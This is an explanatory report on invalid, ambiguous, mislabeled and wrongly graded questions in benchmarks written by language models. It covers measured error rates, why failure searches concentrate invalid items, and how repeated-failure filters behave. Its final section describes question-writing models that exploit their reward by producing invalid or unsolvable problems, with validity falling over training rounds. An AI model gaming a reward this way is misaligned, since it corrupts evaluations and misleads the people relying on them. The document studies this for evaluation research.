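# Invalid, ambiguous and mislabeled questions in model-generated hard test sets

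## What counts as an invalid question, and how hard questions are generated

A benchmark for a language model is a set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Until recently, people wrote nearly all such questions. Evaluators now often have one language model write the questions and a second model answer them, then keep the ones the second model gets wrong. They treat each question in the resulting hard test set as a sign of something the second model cannot do.

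A question is invalid if a wrong mark on it gives no evidence about the model's ability. The question may have no answer, or it may have two good answers when the test credits only one. The recorded answer may be wrong, or the grading software may reject a correct response. A real failure is a wrong answer to a valid question. Anyone who builds or reads a hard test set has to distinguish real failures from invalid questions, and can't do so from the score alone.

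### Why evaluators search for failures

A benchmark is "saturated" when its scores no longer tell the best models apart, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Saturation can happen quickly. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Ask-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds that as models improve, tests take more expertise to write by hand and then saturate sooner.

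A fixed test also reveals only the weaknesses its writers thought of. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model invent tasks for another, or for itself, partly to find unanticipated weaknesses before a model's release. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) used a similar search in *AutoBencher* and found that Gemini Pro, then among the strongest models on existing history benchmarks, did worse than some far smaller models on questions about the Permian extinction and Fordism.

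Safety work relies on such searches too. Li and colleagues also used theirs to find harmful requests that models fail to refuse, and OpenAI uses benchmark results in deployment decisions under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Invalid questions are especially harmful here because impossible questions in a test of a dangerous skill lower the model's score, and the evaluator may conclude that the model lacks the skill.

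### The generate, test and keep loop

The search runs in a loop of four steps.

1. The generator, the model that writes the questions, produces a prompt and a reference answer, which is the answer that counts as correct. For a programming task, a set of hidden tests takes its place.
2. The target model, whose failures the evaluator is looking for, responds to the prompt without seeing the reference answer.
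3. A grader compares the response with the reference answer under a grading rule and records a 1 or a 0. The grader may be a person, a piece of software that matches strings or numbers, or another language model. A language model in this role is an LLM judge, and the term also covers a model that checks the questions themselves.
4. The evaluator keeps the questions that scored 0. Most loops also show the generator what has worked so far, so that the next batch lands closer to the target's weak spots. At the end the evaluator reports the kept questions as weaknesses of the target.

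In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count a prompt x as a failure case when V(f(x), r(x)) = 0, where f(x) is the target's response, r(x) is the reference answer, and V is a verifier that returns 1 when it accepts a response. A 0 can come from the target's error, but also from a flaw in x, r or V. Huang and colleagues warn that evaluators can mistake ambiguous prompts and incorrect reference answers for genuine failures, so they limit the search to questions with checkable answers, and they had people audit the quality of the results. Still, their main measure of success is the share of generated questions that the target gets wrong. For a small Llama model on questions generated from the programming benchmark MBPP, that share was 90%, compared with 46% and 38% for two earlier methods. Invalid questions that pass the checks also raise the share when the target gets them wrong.

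AutoBencher gives its generator feedback by topic. The generator proposes descriptions of small datasets, receives the target model's accuracy on each (for example, 0.9 on important events of the Second World War and 0.7 on the history of science), and proposes further topics meant to lower the accuracy. Li and colleagues define a dataset's difficulty as 1 minus the best model's accuracy on it, so a dataset of only unanswerable questions would have the maximum difficulty. Their full objective partly offsets this because it also rewards datasets on which the models' scores spread out, and a dataset that every model fails gets no reward for spread.

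In *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B five attempts at each problem in the MATH benchmark and collected the ones it missed every time. A second model proposed which concepts explained the failures, and Llama then wrote new problems on those concepts. Llama solved 45% of the hardest batch, which covered modular arithmetic and divisibility, compared with 77% of MATH. But it also wrote more flawed problems on the concepts where it was weakest, and the researchers had to remove invalid, incorrect, incomplete and ambiguous ones before scoring. Each batch had 20 problems, so one flawed problem left in could change the solve rate by five percentage points.

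People can write the questions instead of a model. In the project behind *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), contributors write them, and a question goes forward only if at most three of five current models answer it correctly. The guidelines also require a unique, well-defined answer that nobody could guess. Model scores can establish whether a question meets the difficulty rule, but not whether its answer is unique.

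### Four kinds of invalid question

An unanswerable question has no solution or omits information needed to solve it. An ambiguous question has more than one defensible answer, but the test credits only one. A mislabeled question is clear, but its reference answer is wrong. A wrongly graded question is clear and has a correct reference answer, but the grading rule rejects a correct response. The invented examples below show one of each type beside a real failure.

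| Kind | Prompt | Reference answer | Target's response | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | A farm has 12 more sheep than goats. How many sheep does it have? | 20 | The number of goats is missing. | Model failed |
| Ambiguous | How many days are there between 3 March and 10 March? | 6 | 7 | Model failed |
| Mislabeled | How many prime numbers are smaller than 30? | 9 | 10 | Model failed |
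| Wrongly graded | What is 3 divided by 8? | 0.375 (exact match) | 3/8 | Model failed |
| Valid | How many prime numbers are smaller than 30? | 10 | 9 | Model failed |

Only the bottom row records a mistake by the target. The two rows about primes differ only in who miscounted, and the zeros in a results file don't show who that was.

Published tests contain the same faults. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six physics benchmarks that draw on exercises, examinations and questions from experts. One question asks for the tension in a rope that holds three balls together while a fourth, of the same weight P, rests on top. The reference answer is √6·P/18. The target model gave the equivalent answer P/(3√6) but received a zero, because the grading software measures how far one written expression is from another. Another question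 asks for the lowest energy of a quantum spin system with its coupling constants set to 1, but does not state whether those constants multiply Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. The two readings give energies that differ by a factor of four. The physicists fixed the question by writing out the energy formula.

In programming tasks, OpenAI found hidden tests that enforce implementation details the prompt never mentions. These tests reject working code, so the task is wrongly graded. It also found prompts that omit a requirement the hidden tests enforce and a programmer could not reasonably infer, which makes the task unanswerable as written. Tests that check too little let incomplete programs pass, so a search for failures will miss these tests.

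Some graders for research agents, which are models that carry out long assignments with tools, check for particular wording. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) describes a refusal that was correct in substance but did not match the grader's text pattern, and a correct diagnosis that lacked the section headings the grader checked for. A 0/1 score doesn't show these grading errors, so finding them requires reading the transcript.

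Researchers classify these faults differently. The Stanford AI Lab lists ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading issues (such as a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00"), but has no separate category for questions that have no answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) has two categories, mislabeled solutions and poorly written questions. Ansari and colleagues call any defect in the prompt or the reference answer a "benchmark error". *Healthy LLMs?* (2025), on British public-health guidance, also treats a multiple-choice question as invalid if the option marked correct is clearly less accurate than another one. Comparing error rates across studies therefore requires knowing which defects each study counted.

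### Hard, obscure and tricky questions

A valid question can be of any difficulty, but its prompt must state or imply everything a solver needs, and its credited answer must be correct. Ansari and colleagues examined the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the models they tested, kept missing even after the physicists had corrected the benchmarks. On three tricky questions, the model was at fault. One, about the interference of sodium light, explicitly excludes a wavelength that all four attempts used. On another, the model correctly found three symmetry factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. On the third, all four attempts accepted a claim about superconductivity that fails when electrons cannot hop between sites, a case the question allows.

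An obscure question can still be valid. For example, a question about the population of one village in the 1911 census is valid if the record survives and gives a single figure, though an evaluator may see little value in asking it.

The line between valid and invalid questions is hardest to draw when a prompt leaves something unstated, and every prompt does. Ansari and colleagues treat a missing assumption as a defect only if the answer depends on it and a reader cannot infer it unambiguously. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which re-examines the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, allows an assumption to go unstated if it is standard in the field. OpenAI gave its reviewing agents the surrounding code, because nearby files and project conventions often resolve an apparent ambiguity. All three approaches depend on what a competent reader can infer. When a field has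 two conventions and the prompt names neither, even a competent reader cannot tell which one applies. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) groups such questions with those that have duplicate options or near-equivalent choices. These questions may be tolerable in training data, where noise averages out over many examples, but they make poor test questions because the test treats each label as the truth.

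A target model's failure doesn't show whether a question is hard or invalid. Pratt and colleagues point out that if a question only has to make a model fail, its writer can ask for something impossible, such as guessing a number between one and a million. A correct answer from any solver is better evidence that the question is valid. In *The Token Games* (2026), models set puzzles for one another, and 95% of the valid puzzles were solved by at least one of the opponent and the model that wrote the puzzle, which tried again without its notes. The other 5% were mainly the hardest puzzles from the strongest puzzle-writers, which is consistent with real difficulty but doesn't prove that those puzzles have solutions.

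### Where the fault sits, and questions that stay undecided

A question's validity depends on its parts, including the prompt and the reference answer, and on how they fit together. The prompt about sheep and goats is invalid with the reference answer "20" but would be valid with "the information is insufficient". *Soohak* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, applies this by turning submissions rejected as unsolvable or without a unique answer into refusal questions, on which a model earns credit by explaining what is wrong with the prompt. A specific numerical answer or a refusal that ignores the mathematics counts as an error.

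Zhai and colleagues judge the problem and the answer separately. A problem is valid if it is self-consistent and specific enough to have a unique or properly qualified solution. An answer is valid if it is correct for that problem, including its units, format and equivalent forms. They sort defects into 19 categories, but a test builder mainly needs to know which part is at fault, because that determines the repair. If the prompt changes, every model has to answer again, whereas a new reference answer or grading rule only requires regrading the stored responses. Faulty grading takes more work to find, according to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), because reviewers have to read model outputs as well as the question and its reference answer.

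An invalid question can also go undetected because models' answers to it are marked correct. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* notes that if every model happens to read an ambiguous prompt the way its writer did, their answers all match the key. A review that checks only the questions models got wrong therefore gives a lower bound on the number of invalid questions in a test.

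After careful review, Zhai and colleagues classed 689 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as "uncertain", either because the experts disagreed or because settling the question would have taken non-standard assumptions, outside authorities or knowledge the reviewers lacked. It is not yet known whether these questions are valid, so a model's failure on one of them is hard to interpret.

Undecided questions make it harder to measure a generator's base error rate, the share of invalid questions among all the questions it writes, before any are selected because models fail them. The counting rule can matter a lot, as it does in FaultyScience, a dataset in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026). Two trained annotators independently judged whether science questions were unsolvable or ill-posed as written. Both said yes to 2,610 questions, exactly one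 said yes to 13,198, and the remaining 2,183 were discarded. About 15% of the pool is invalid if two votes are required, and about 88% if one is enough. Neither figure is a base error rate, because the dataset was built to collect flawed questions, including borderline ones. A random sample of a generator's output would probably divide annotators less. Still, a base error rate means little unless it is reported with the number of reviewers who had to agree and what happened to the questions on which they did not.

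## Error rates measured in model-written question sets

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) ran an early large check of model-written questions in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used language models to write and filter 154 datasets, then hired crowd workers to judge the results. The workers rated the questions as highly relevant to the behavior each dataset was meant to test and agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels, depending on the dataset. In some cases, they agreed with the model-written labels more often than with those in comparable human-written datasets.

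Those figures don't carry over to hard questions. Most of the datasets covered a model's opinions and personality. A typical question gave a statement, such as a wish for more power, and asked whether the model would say it. The label recorded which answer would show the trait. The generator had written the statement to fit that trait, so it could hardly get the label wrong. A generator has many more chances to err on a physics question or a programming task, because it also has to solve the problem. In five later studies, people checked questions of this harder kind.

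### Knowledge, mathematics and medicine

Li and colleagues measured the error rate of AutoBencher, which used GPT-4 Turbo to generate questions. The model wrote each history, economics and science question and its answer from a Wikipedia article. For mathematics, it wrote Python code and took the output as the answer. Computer science PhD students checked the mathematics questions, and crowd workers checked the rest. Overall, 5% of the reference answers were wrong. The rate was about 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science. (The study's text gives 7.2% for science and 6.7% for history, but its table reverses the two figures.) Li and colleagues compare the overall rate with the 1 to 5% of labels that are wrong in datasets made by people.

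The researchers also checked the prompts for their safety test, in which the correct response is always a refusal. A harmless prompt is therefore mislabeled, since a model that answers it is marked wrong. At least two crowd workers rated each prompt from 1 (safe to answer) to 5 (extreme harm). The researchers dropped the prompts that averaged 1, about 2% of the total. With a cut-off of 2, they would have dropped 4%.

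In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) checked the output of BenchMaker, a system that writes multiple-choice questions from a short description of what the test should cover. Its generator, GPT-4o mini by default, reviews each part of a question as it writes it, and later answers the finished question several times. If its majority answer differs from the recorded one, it compares the reasoning for each and chooses between the answers. The researchers then read 80 randomly chosen questions. Three had the wrong option marked correct and three had no correct option, so 6 of the 80 (7.5%) were invalid.

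An LLM judge flagged 5 of the same 80 questions, or about 6%, which is close to the human figure. But it caught only 3 of the 6 questions the researchers had found invalid, and the other 2 it flagged were ones they had accepted. With numbers this small, the match between the totals may be luck. Even if it isn't, a judge like this can help estimate an error rate but can't be trusted to decide which questions to delete.

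*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared models as question writers. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people think). Two more models took part in one of these subjects, and the full set came to 16,669 questions. Two raters independently checked 25 questions from each of the six, and both completed their ratings for 146 of these 150. At least one rater saw a fatal flaw in 5 of the 146 (3.4%), but both saw it in only one. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next had each written two of the five, and Gemini 2.5 Flash one. The other three generators had none, but a generator with no flaws in 25 questions could still have a true rate as high as 14%.

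The automatic filters in the same project removed far more questions (1,776, or 11%). They combined format checks, a test of whether an answer could be scored, and an LLM judge that checked for ambiguity and wrong reference answers. The share removed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for Qwen3-Next. It rose with the difficulty the generator had assigned, from 4% at the easiest of five levels to 20% at the hardest. The filters removed 19% of questions written to target models' weaknesses and 8% of ordinary ones.

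Some of this increase may be an artifact. The judge saw a sample of the models' answers, so it could have taken a run of wrong answers as a sign of a bad question. The filters also removed questions that were merely hard to score. Still, a set's average error rate may understate the rate among its hardest questions.

### Programming problems and open-ended tasks

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a programming benchmark generated by DeepSeek-V3. The model turned real code from GitHub into self-contained solutions and wrote test inputs for them. Running the solutions on those inputs produced the expected outputs, and the model wrote the problem statements last. The expected outputs are dependable because a working program returned them, but a statement may omit something the hidden tests check.

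Six professional annotators judged problems in six of the benchmark's 20 programming languages. They accepted 87.6% of the problems, ranging from 83.5% in Python to 93.3% in Shell. The most common fault was an incomplete problem statement. Some tests called a function or class that the statement did not name, and others required particular wording in an edge case that the statement did not cover. Chou and colleagues found similar gaps in BigCodeBench, a human-annotated benchmark.

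Lu and colleagues surveyed people online about tasks that GPT-4o had written for itself. Their system kept 1,330 tasks from 5,000 rounds of proposals, on subjects ranging from Sudoku to legal texts. Participants read a short description of a task, its instructions and GPT-4o's response, then said whether the instructions made sense and whether the response was correct. They judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid.

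Grading also introduced errors. Either a short program or GPT-4o itself marked each response, and the F1 score of these marks against the participants' judgments was 0.86. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect match.) Agreement was lowest on the tasks that participants rated very difficult, which are the tasks people look for when searching for failures.

On the whole the automatic grader scored answers slightly too high, but it also rejected some correct ones. It failed GPT-4o for giving 490π/3 as the volume of a truncated cone with height 10 and radii 5 and 3. It also failed the answer "1, -2.5" to the equation 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0. Both answers are right, but the results count them as failures.

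### The figures side by side

The table gives the share of questions that the checkers rejected, with a 95% interval from the exact binomial method. Roughly, the interval contains the true rates that could easily have produced the observed count. For AutoCodeBench and the GPT-4o tasks, only the maximum number checked is available. AutoCodeBench has 1,133 problems across the six programming languages, and the GPT-4o survey cost $329.25 at 25 cents a rating, which paid for at most 1,317 ratings. The intervals in those two rows assume these maximums, so the real ones are at least as wide.

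| Study and generator | Checkers | Number checked | Which questions | Rejected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | PhD students for mathematics, crowd workers for the rest | Not stated | Topics on which models scored low | 5% | No count to compute it from |
| Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | The researchers | 80 | Random, after self-correction | 6 (7.5%) | 2.8 to 15.6% |
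| Chou and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 | Six professional annotators | At most 1,133 | Six languages, after filtering | 12.4% | 10.5 to 14.4%, or wider |
| Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o | Online participants | At most 1,317 ratings | Tasks that passed a novelty filter | 7.8% | 6.4 to 9.4%, or wider |
| Zheng and colleagues, six models | Two raters | 146 | 25 per generator, across quality levels | 5 (3.4%) | 1.1 to 7.8% |

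The intervals for the 80 and the 146 questions overlap heavily, so these counts can't show that the BenchBench generators made fewer errors than GPT-4o mini. Estimating a rate of 7.5% to within two percentage points requires a random sample of about 670 questions, more than eight times as many as Yuan and colleagues read.

### Why the rates are not comparable

The intervals cover only the luck of the draw. The differences in method between the studies are probably larger.

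The studies differ in who checked the questions and how closely. Lu and colleagues' participants had up to two minutes per task, but their pay of 25 cents a task and an average of $15.79 an hour implies that they took just under one minute on average to judge the instructions, the difficulty and the response. Li and colleagues' crowd workers compared each answer with a Wikipedia paragraph that GPT-4 Turbo had selected, and saw the full article only if the paragraph did not contain the answer. Chou and colleagues' annotators were professionals, but they worked from a written critique by DeepSeek-R1, which had already screened the problems, so they could easily miss a defect that it had missed. Yuan and colleagues checked their own system's output, so they knew the material but had a stake in the result.

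The studies also counted different things as errors. Li and colleagues counted wrong answers, which can miss flaws like those in two of their sample questions. One asks for a byproduct of Henry Ford's decision to raise wages substantially, and the reference answer is that the workers could now afford to become customers. Lower staff turnover would be just as good an answer, so the question is ambiguous. Another asks what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct shelled sea animals, during the Permian–Triassic extinction. The reference answer describes a loss ten million years before the main event, but a worker who finds it in the Wikipedia paragraph will probably mark it correct.

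Lu and colleagues checked whether the instructions made sense, but not whether they could be met. They present one GPT-4o response as a surprising success in spatial reasoning. The task describes a solid by its projections. The front view is a square with 4-unit sides topped by a triangle 3 units high, for a total height of 7 units, but the side view is only 5 units tall including its triangle. On a plain reading, no such solid exists, yet GPT-4o received credit for calling it a square pyramid.

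Another response is presented as a failure to follow simple steps. The task was to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalize each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o left "Dog" in place. A case-sensitive program that followed the steps in order would have done the same, because the sentence no longer contains "dog" after the second step. Most people would probably expect "Cat", but the instructions don't specify whether the replacement should be case-sensitive.

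In AutoCodeBench, the annotators assumed that the problem statement was correct and checked whether the tests matched it. They also accepted tests that missed some edge cases. BenchBench's 3.4% rate counts only flaws that a rater considered fatal, so it may exclude milder ambiguities. The rate would fall to 0.7% if both raters had to agree.

Filtering matters at least as much, since most of these figures describe the questions left after a model had rejected some. Chou and colleagues compared five models' pass rates on a sample of AutoCodeBench problems before and after DeepSeek-R1 screened them, and the rates rose by 5 to 7.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, went from 17.1% to 22.0%. Even if the model had failed every discarded problem, the screening must have removed at least about a fifth of the sample to raise the pass rate that much. Some of the discarded problems were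 surely sound, because DeepSeek-R1 also makes mistakes. But the annotators still rejected 12.4% after this screening, so the generator's error rate before screening was probably well above 12.4%.

Yuan and colleagues made a similar comparison for mathematics questions before and after BenchMaker's two self-correction steps. An LLM judge scored the questions' soundness on a scale where the human-written MATH benchmark is fixed at 1, and the score rose from 0.62 to 1.02. The tested models' average error rate on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 63% to 52%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that wrong labels had inflated the error rate. The corrections may also have removed sound questions that the generator found too hard, and the data don't separate these two effects.

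When they then pushed the generator to write harder questions, the error rate rose to 77% and the soundness score fell to 0.93. That fall is hard to interpret, because judges of this kind tend to give hard questions lower scores. On MATH, where Yuan and colleagues assumed every question was sound, the judge still scored harder questions lower because it wrote longer analyses of them, and longer analyses contained more mistakes. The scores above include a correction for length, but a correction fitted on average may not work as well on hard questions.

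Finally, the studies chose their samples in different ways. Yuan and colleagues drew theirs at random. Zheng and colleagues took equal numbers from each generator and spread them over quality levels, so their 3.4% is not the error rate for the whole pool. Chou and colleagues had already dropped every problem that a weaker model solved in all ten attempts, which removed a quarter of the Python problems. Li and colleagues used questions on topics chosen partly because models did badly on them.

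Li and colleagues gave crowd workers the same topics as the generated questions and access to Wikipedia, and asked them to write challenging questions. In economics, the best model missed 13% of the human-written questions and 32% of the generated ones. The gap was 21 percentage points in science and 17 in history. Wrong reference answers, which affected 3 to 7% of the questions, can explain only a small part of these gaps. The rest must come from the generated questions being harder, or from ambiguities that nobody counted.

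### A plausible range for the base error rate

A base error rate of 3 to 15% is plausible for a question set written by a model and filtered by automatic checks. The low end comes from BenchBench, and the high end comes from the AutoCodeBench figure and the top of the interval around BenchMaker's 7.5%. Short factual and multiple-choice questions probably fall in the lower half of this range. Programming problems with hidden tests fall near the top, because the problem statement has to specify everything the tests check. Unfiltered output is likely to have more errors, as the screening of AutoCodeBench suggests.

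These rates may be too high or too low. All five studies used generators that newer models have since surpassed, and a stronger generator should make fewer mistakes on a question of a given difficulty. But evaluators ask stronger generators for harder questions, and a model that answers questions well does not necessarily write them well. Zheng and colleagues ranked models on both skills and found only a moderate correlation, about 0.37. Most of the checks could also miss some ambiguous questions, so the true rates may be higher than the measured ones. A test builder is better off checking a few hundred of their own questions than relying on a figure from this range.

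For ranking models, a rate of this size may do little harm. Yuan and colleagues suppose that a share K of the questions is invalid and that every model gets the same fraction p of those right. A model with observed accuracy a then has a true accuracy of (a − K·p)/(1 − K) on the valid questions. The unknown p cancels when one model's accuracy is subtracted from another's, so the invalid questions multiply the gap between two models by 1 − K but leave their order unchanged. The argument fails if models do not do equally well on invalid questions, for example because one of them resembles the generator and gives the answer the generator intended. It also doesn't show whether a particular failure is real.

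The range describes questions drawn from the whole set, not just those the target model failed. In AutoCodeBench, the share of invalid problems could be much higher among the failures. Annotators rejected 12.4% of the problems in the six languages they checked. Claude Opus 4, the best model Chou and colleagues tested, failed 55.4% of the problems in those languages. If it failed all the invalid ones, they made up 22% of its failures. About a third of the problems were not solved by any model tested, and if these included all the invalid ones, 37% of them were invalid.

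## Why a search for failures collects invalid questions

A target model usually fails invalid questions far more often than valid ones, so invalid questions make up a larger share of its failures than of the whole question set.

### The selection formula

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions and 60 of them (6%) are invalid, a rate within the plausible range of 3 to 15%. The target fails 95% of the invalid questions and 10% of the 940 valid ones. The evaluator collects 57 invalid questions and 94 real failures, 151 in all. So 38% of the reported weaknesses are false, even though only 6% of the questions were invalid.

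In general, let e be the base error rate, g the target's failure rate on invalid questions and f its failure rate on valid ones. The invalid share of failures is

eg / (eg + (1 − e)f)

This is Bayes' rule, with the failures that come from invalid questions in the numerator and all failures in the denominator. The ratio of invalid to real failures is e/(1 − e) times g/f. Before the search there are 60 invalid questions to 940 valid ones, and the search multiplies that ratio by g/f, which is 9.5 here. A search for failures therefore raises the share of invalid questions whenever g is larger than f.

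Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the same relation for image benchmarks. The share of wrong labels among the images that models fail equals the share of wrong labels in the whole set, multiplied by the models' failure rate on mislabeled images and divided by their failure rate on all images. This version is useful when an evaluator knows the overall failure rate, 15.1% in the example, but can't measure g and f separately. The invalid share of failures can't exceed the base error rate divided by the overall failure rate, which is 6/15.1, or about 40%. The 22% given above for Claude Opus 4 on AutoCodeBench comes from this calculation.

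The result depends heavily on e. The invalid share of failures is 23% at a base error rate of 3%, and 63% at 15%. The result also depends on g, and 95% is an assumption. That value suits questions with free-form answers, because a target is unlikely to give a particular wrong number. On a four-option question with the wrong option marked correct, a target that guesses will pass a quarter of the time. With g at 50%, the invalid share in the example falls to 24%.

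Researchers objected to tests built from failures before large models wrote the questions. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that examples on which current models fail do not necessarily make a useful benchmark. They noted in a footnote that any model that makes errors could be given a test made up entirely of its errors. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 models to filter four language datasets, removing the examples that were easy for that model. The remaining examples were disproportionately ones on which human annotators had disagreed.

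### Why the problem grows as models improve

In the table the questions stay the same and only the target changes.

| Target's failure rate on valid questions | Real failures | Invalid questions failed | Invalid share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 376 | 57 | 13% |
| 10% | 94 | 57 | 38% |
| 6% | 56 | 57 | 50% |
| 2% | 19 | 57 | 75% |

A stronger target makes fewer real errors, but it is usually still marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. If 6% of the generated questions are invalid, they make up a small share of a weak model's failures but most of a very strong model's. To hold the invalid share of failures at 13% while the target's failure rate on valid questions falls from 40% to 2%, the generator's error rate would have to fall from 6% to about 0.3%.

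*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* re-examined samples from fifteen older benchmarks written by people and found that, on most of them, label noise explained more than half of the models' failures.

The same arithmetic applies to grading mistakes. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The company used 21 LLM judges, each looking for one kind of failure in its products' output. On a benchmark of 2,482 cases, the judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real. They had given about 52,000 verdicts, so roughly 8% of verdicts were false alarms. Even a 1% rate would have produced about 520 false alarms against a few dozen real failures. In the running example, a grader that rejects 1% of correct answers would add eight or nine false failures to the 57, which is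 a minor addition when there are 94 real failures but not when there are 19.

### Why repeated failure makes it worse

Evaluators often ask the target a question several times and keep it only if every answer is marked wrong. Fu and colleagues, who required five failures out of five, reasoned that such failures are unlikely to be chance and more likely reflect systematic weaknesses. Repetition does rule out chance, but a wrong reference answer can also cause repeated failures, because it rejects the right answer every time.

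Suppose the target always fails 4% of the 940 valid questions, or about 38, and fails each of the other 902 by chance one time in sixteen. That adds about 56 failures, which gives the same 94 on the first attempt. The chance of failing one of the 902 four times in a row is 1 in 65,536, so practically none of them remain if the evaluator keeps only questions the target fails all four times. If the target also always fails the 57 invalid questions, the evaluator keeps 38 real failures and 57 invalid questions, and the invalid share rises from 38% to 60%.

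Most of the increase comes with the second attempt, which raises the share to 58%. Attempts after the fourth change almost nothing, because the only questions left are ones the target always fails. The 56 discarded failures were real, but they showed unreliability rather than a fixed gap in ability, so an evaluator may accept losing them.

Requiring repeated failures can filter out ambiguous questions, but it leaves mislabeled and unanswerable ones in the set. If the target picks the credited reading of an ambiguous question half of the time, it fails all four of four attempts only one time in sixteen, so the requirement would remove most questions of this kind. It would not remove those for which the target always picks the same uncredited reading.

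Requiring several models to fail has much the same effect as repeating the question. Guo measured this effect on images. Other researchers had relabeled all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, so the true share of wrong labels was known. Guo applied increasingly strict failure searches, using up to 66 classifiers. The table also gives results for CIFAR-10, a smaller image set, and VQA v2, a set of questions about pictures. For VQA v2, it counts disputed answers, which are those that fewer than half of ten annotators gave.

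| Test set | Defect counted | Whole set | One model fails | Strictest search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Wrong label | 11.1% | 28% | 61% (all 66 classifiers fail) |
| CIFAR-10 | Wrong label | 0.8% | 5 to 6.5% | About half (7 of 13 images in one search) |
| VQA v2 | Disputed answer | 19% | 44% | 66% (all 6 models fail) |

CIFAR-10 shows the effect of a strong target model most clearly. Fewer than 1% of its labels are wrong, but the best classifiers miss so few of the correctly labeled images that the wrong labels account for about half of their remaining errors.

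Of the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers failed, 61% had wrong labels. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, so a classifier could have named something that was really there. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labeled object, which is the kind of image such a search is meant to find. Guo also ranked the ImageNet images by the classifiers' average confidence in the given label, which is a way of finding label errors. Of the 1,892 lowest-ranked images, 58% had wrong labels and 77% were also among the images that all the classifiers failed. A strict search for failures therefore returns largely the same images as a search for label errors.

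These percentages come from images labeled by people, so they don't transfer directly to model-written questions. They also describe the search results before anyone checks them. For ImageNet-A, a published set of images that classifiers get wrong, human annotators picked out clear images after the search. Judging by one annotator's labels for a sample, about 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, which is no higher than ImageNet's own rate.

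Some builders take universal failure as a sign of a faulty question, the opposite of Fu and colleagues' reading. *X-Coder* (2026), which generates programming tasks for training, used GPT-5-High as a stand-in for the strongest available solver. The model's program passed fewer than a fifth of the tests on 3% of the tasks. *X-Coder* treats these tasks as probably ambiguous, unsolvable or wrongly tested. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) remove any item that every judge gets wrong from *RankJudge*, their model-written test for LLM judges, because such an item can't help to rank the judges and is likely to be mislabeled.

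Either reading can be right, depending on whether most of the questions that the target always fails are valid or invalid. In the example, 38 are valid and 57 are invalid, so a defect is the better guess. A weaker target that always failed 30% of the valid questions would fail 282 of them and the same 57 invalid ones, so a weakness would be the better guess.

### How a search can raise the error rate itself

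The base error rate has been fixed at 6% so far, but a search that uses feedback can raise it. Suppose the target fails 10% of the valid questions in each of two topics, but the generator's error rate is 3% in the first and 15% in the second. With g at 95%, the target appears to fail 13% of questions in the first topic and 23% in the second. A generator that receives the target's accuracy on each topic, as in AutoBencher, will write more questions on the second, even though the target is equally able in both and the difference comes from the generator's own errors.

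Training the generator strengthens this pressure. Usually, the generator writes problems and receives a reward equal to 1 minus the accuracy of a second model that tries to solve them. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* that the generator can easily exploit this reward. An invalid problem on which the solver scores zero earns the maximum reward and takes far less skill to write than a valid hard problem.

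In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the share of valid questions in R-Zero, a training method in which one copy of a small model writes mathematics problems and another solves them, in alternating rounds. R-Zero rewards the writer for disagreement among the solver's answers rather than for outright failure, and the reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The researchers had GPT-5.6-Sol check 200 questions from each round, and the valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

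R-Zero then keeps only the questions on which between 30 and 80% of the solver's answers agree, which it treats as a sign of moderate difficulty. In the fifth round this filter lowered the valid share further, to 27.6%. Based on the valid shares before and after filtering, an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass. This is probably because a missing condition or a contradiction makes the solver's answers vary, much as real difficulty does.

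These questions were used for training, not testing, and a model judged their validity. The fall in validity over five rounds also doesn't prove that the writer learned to exploit the reward, because the writer may instead have lost the ability to write sound questions as training went on.

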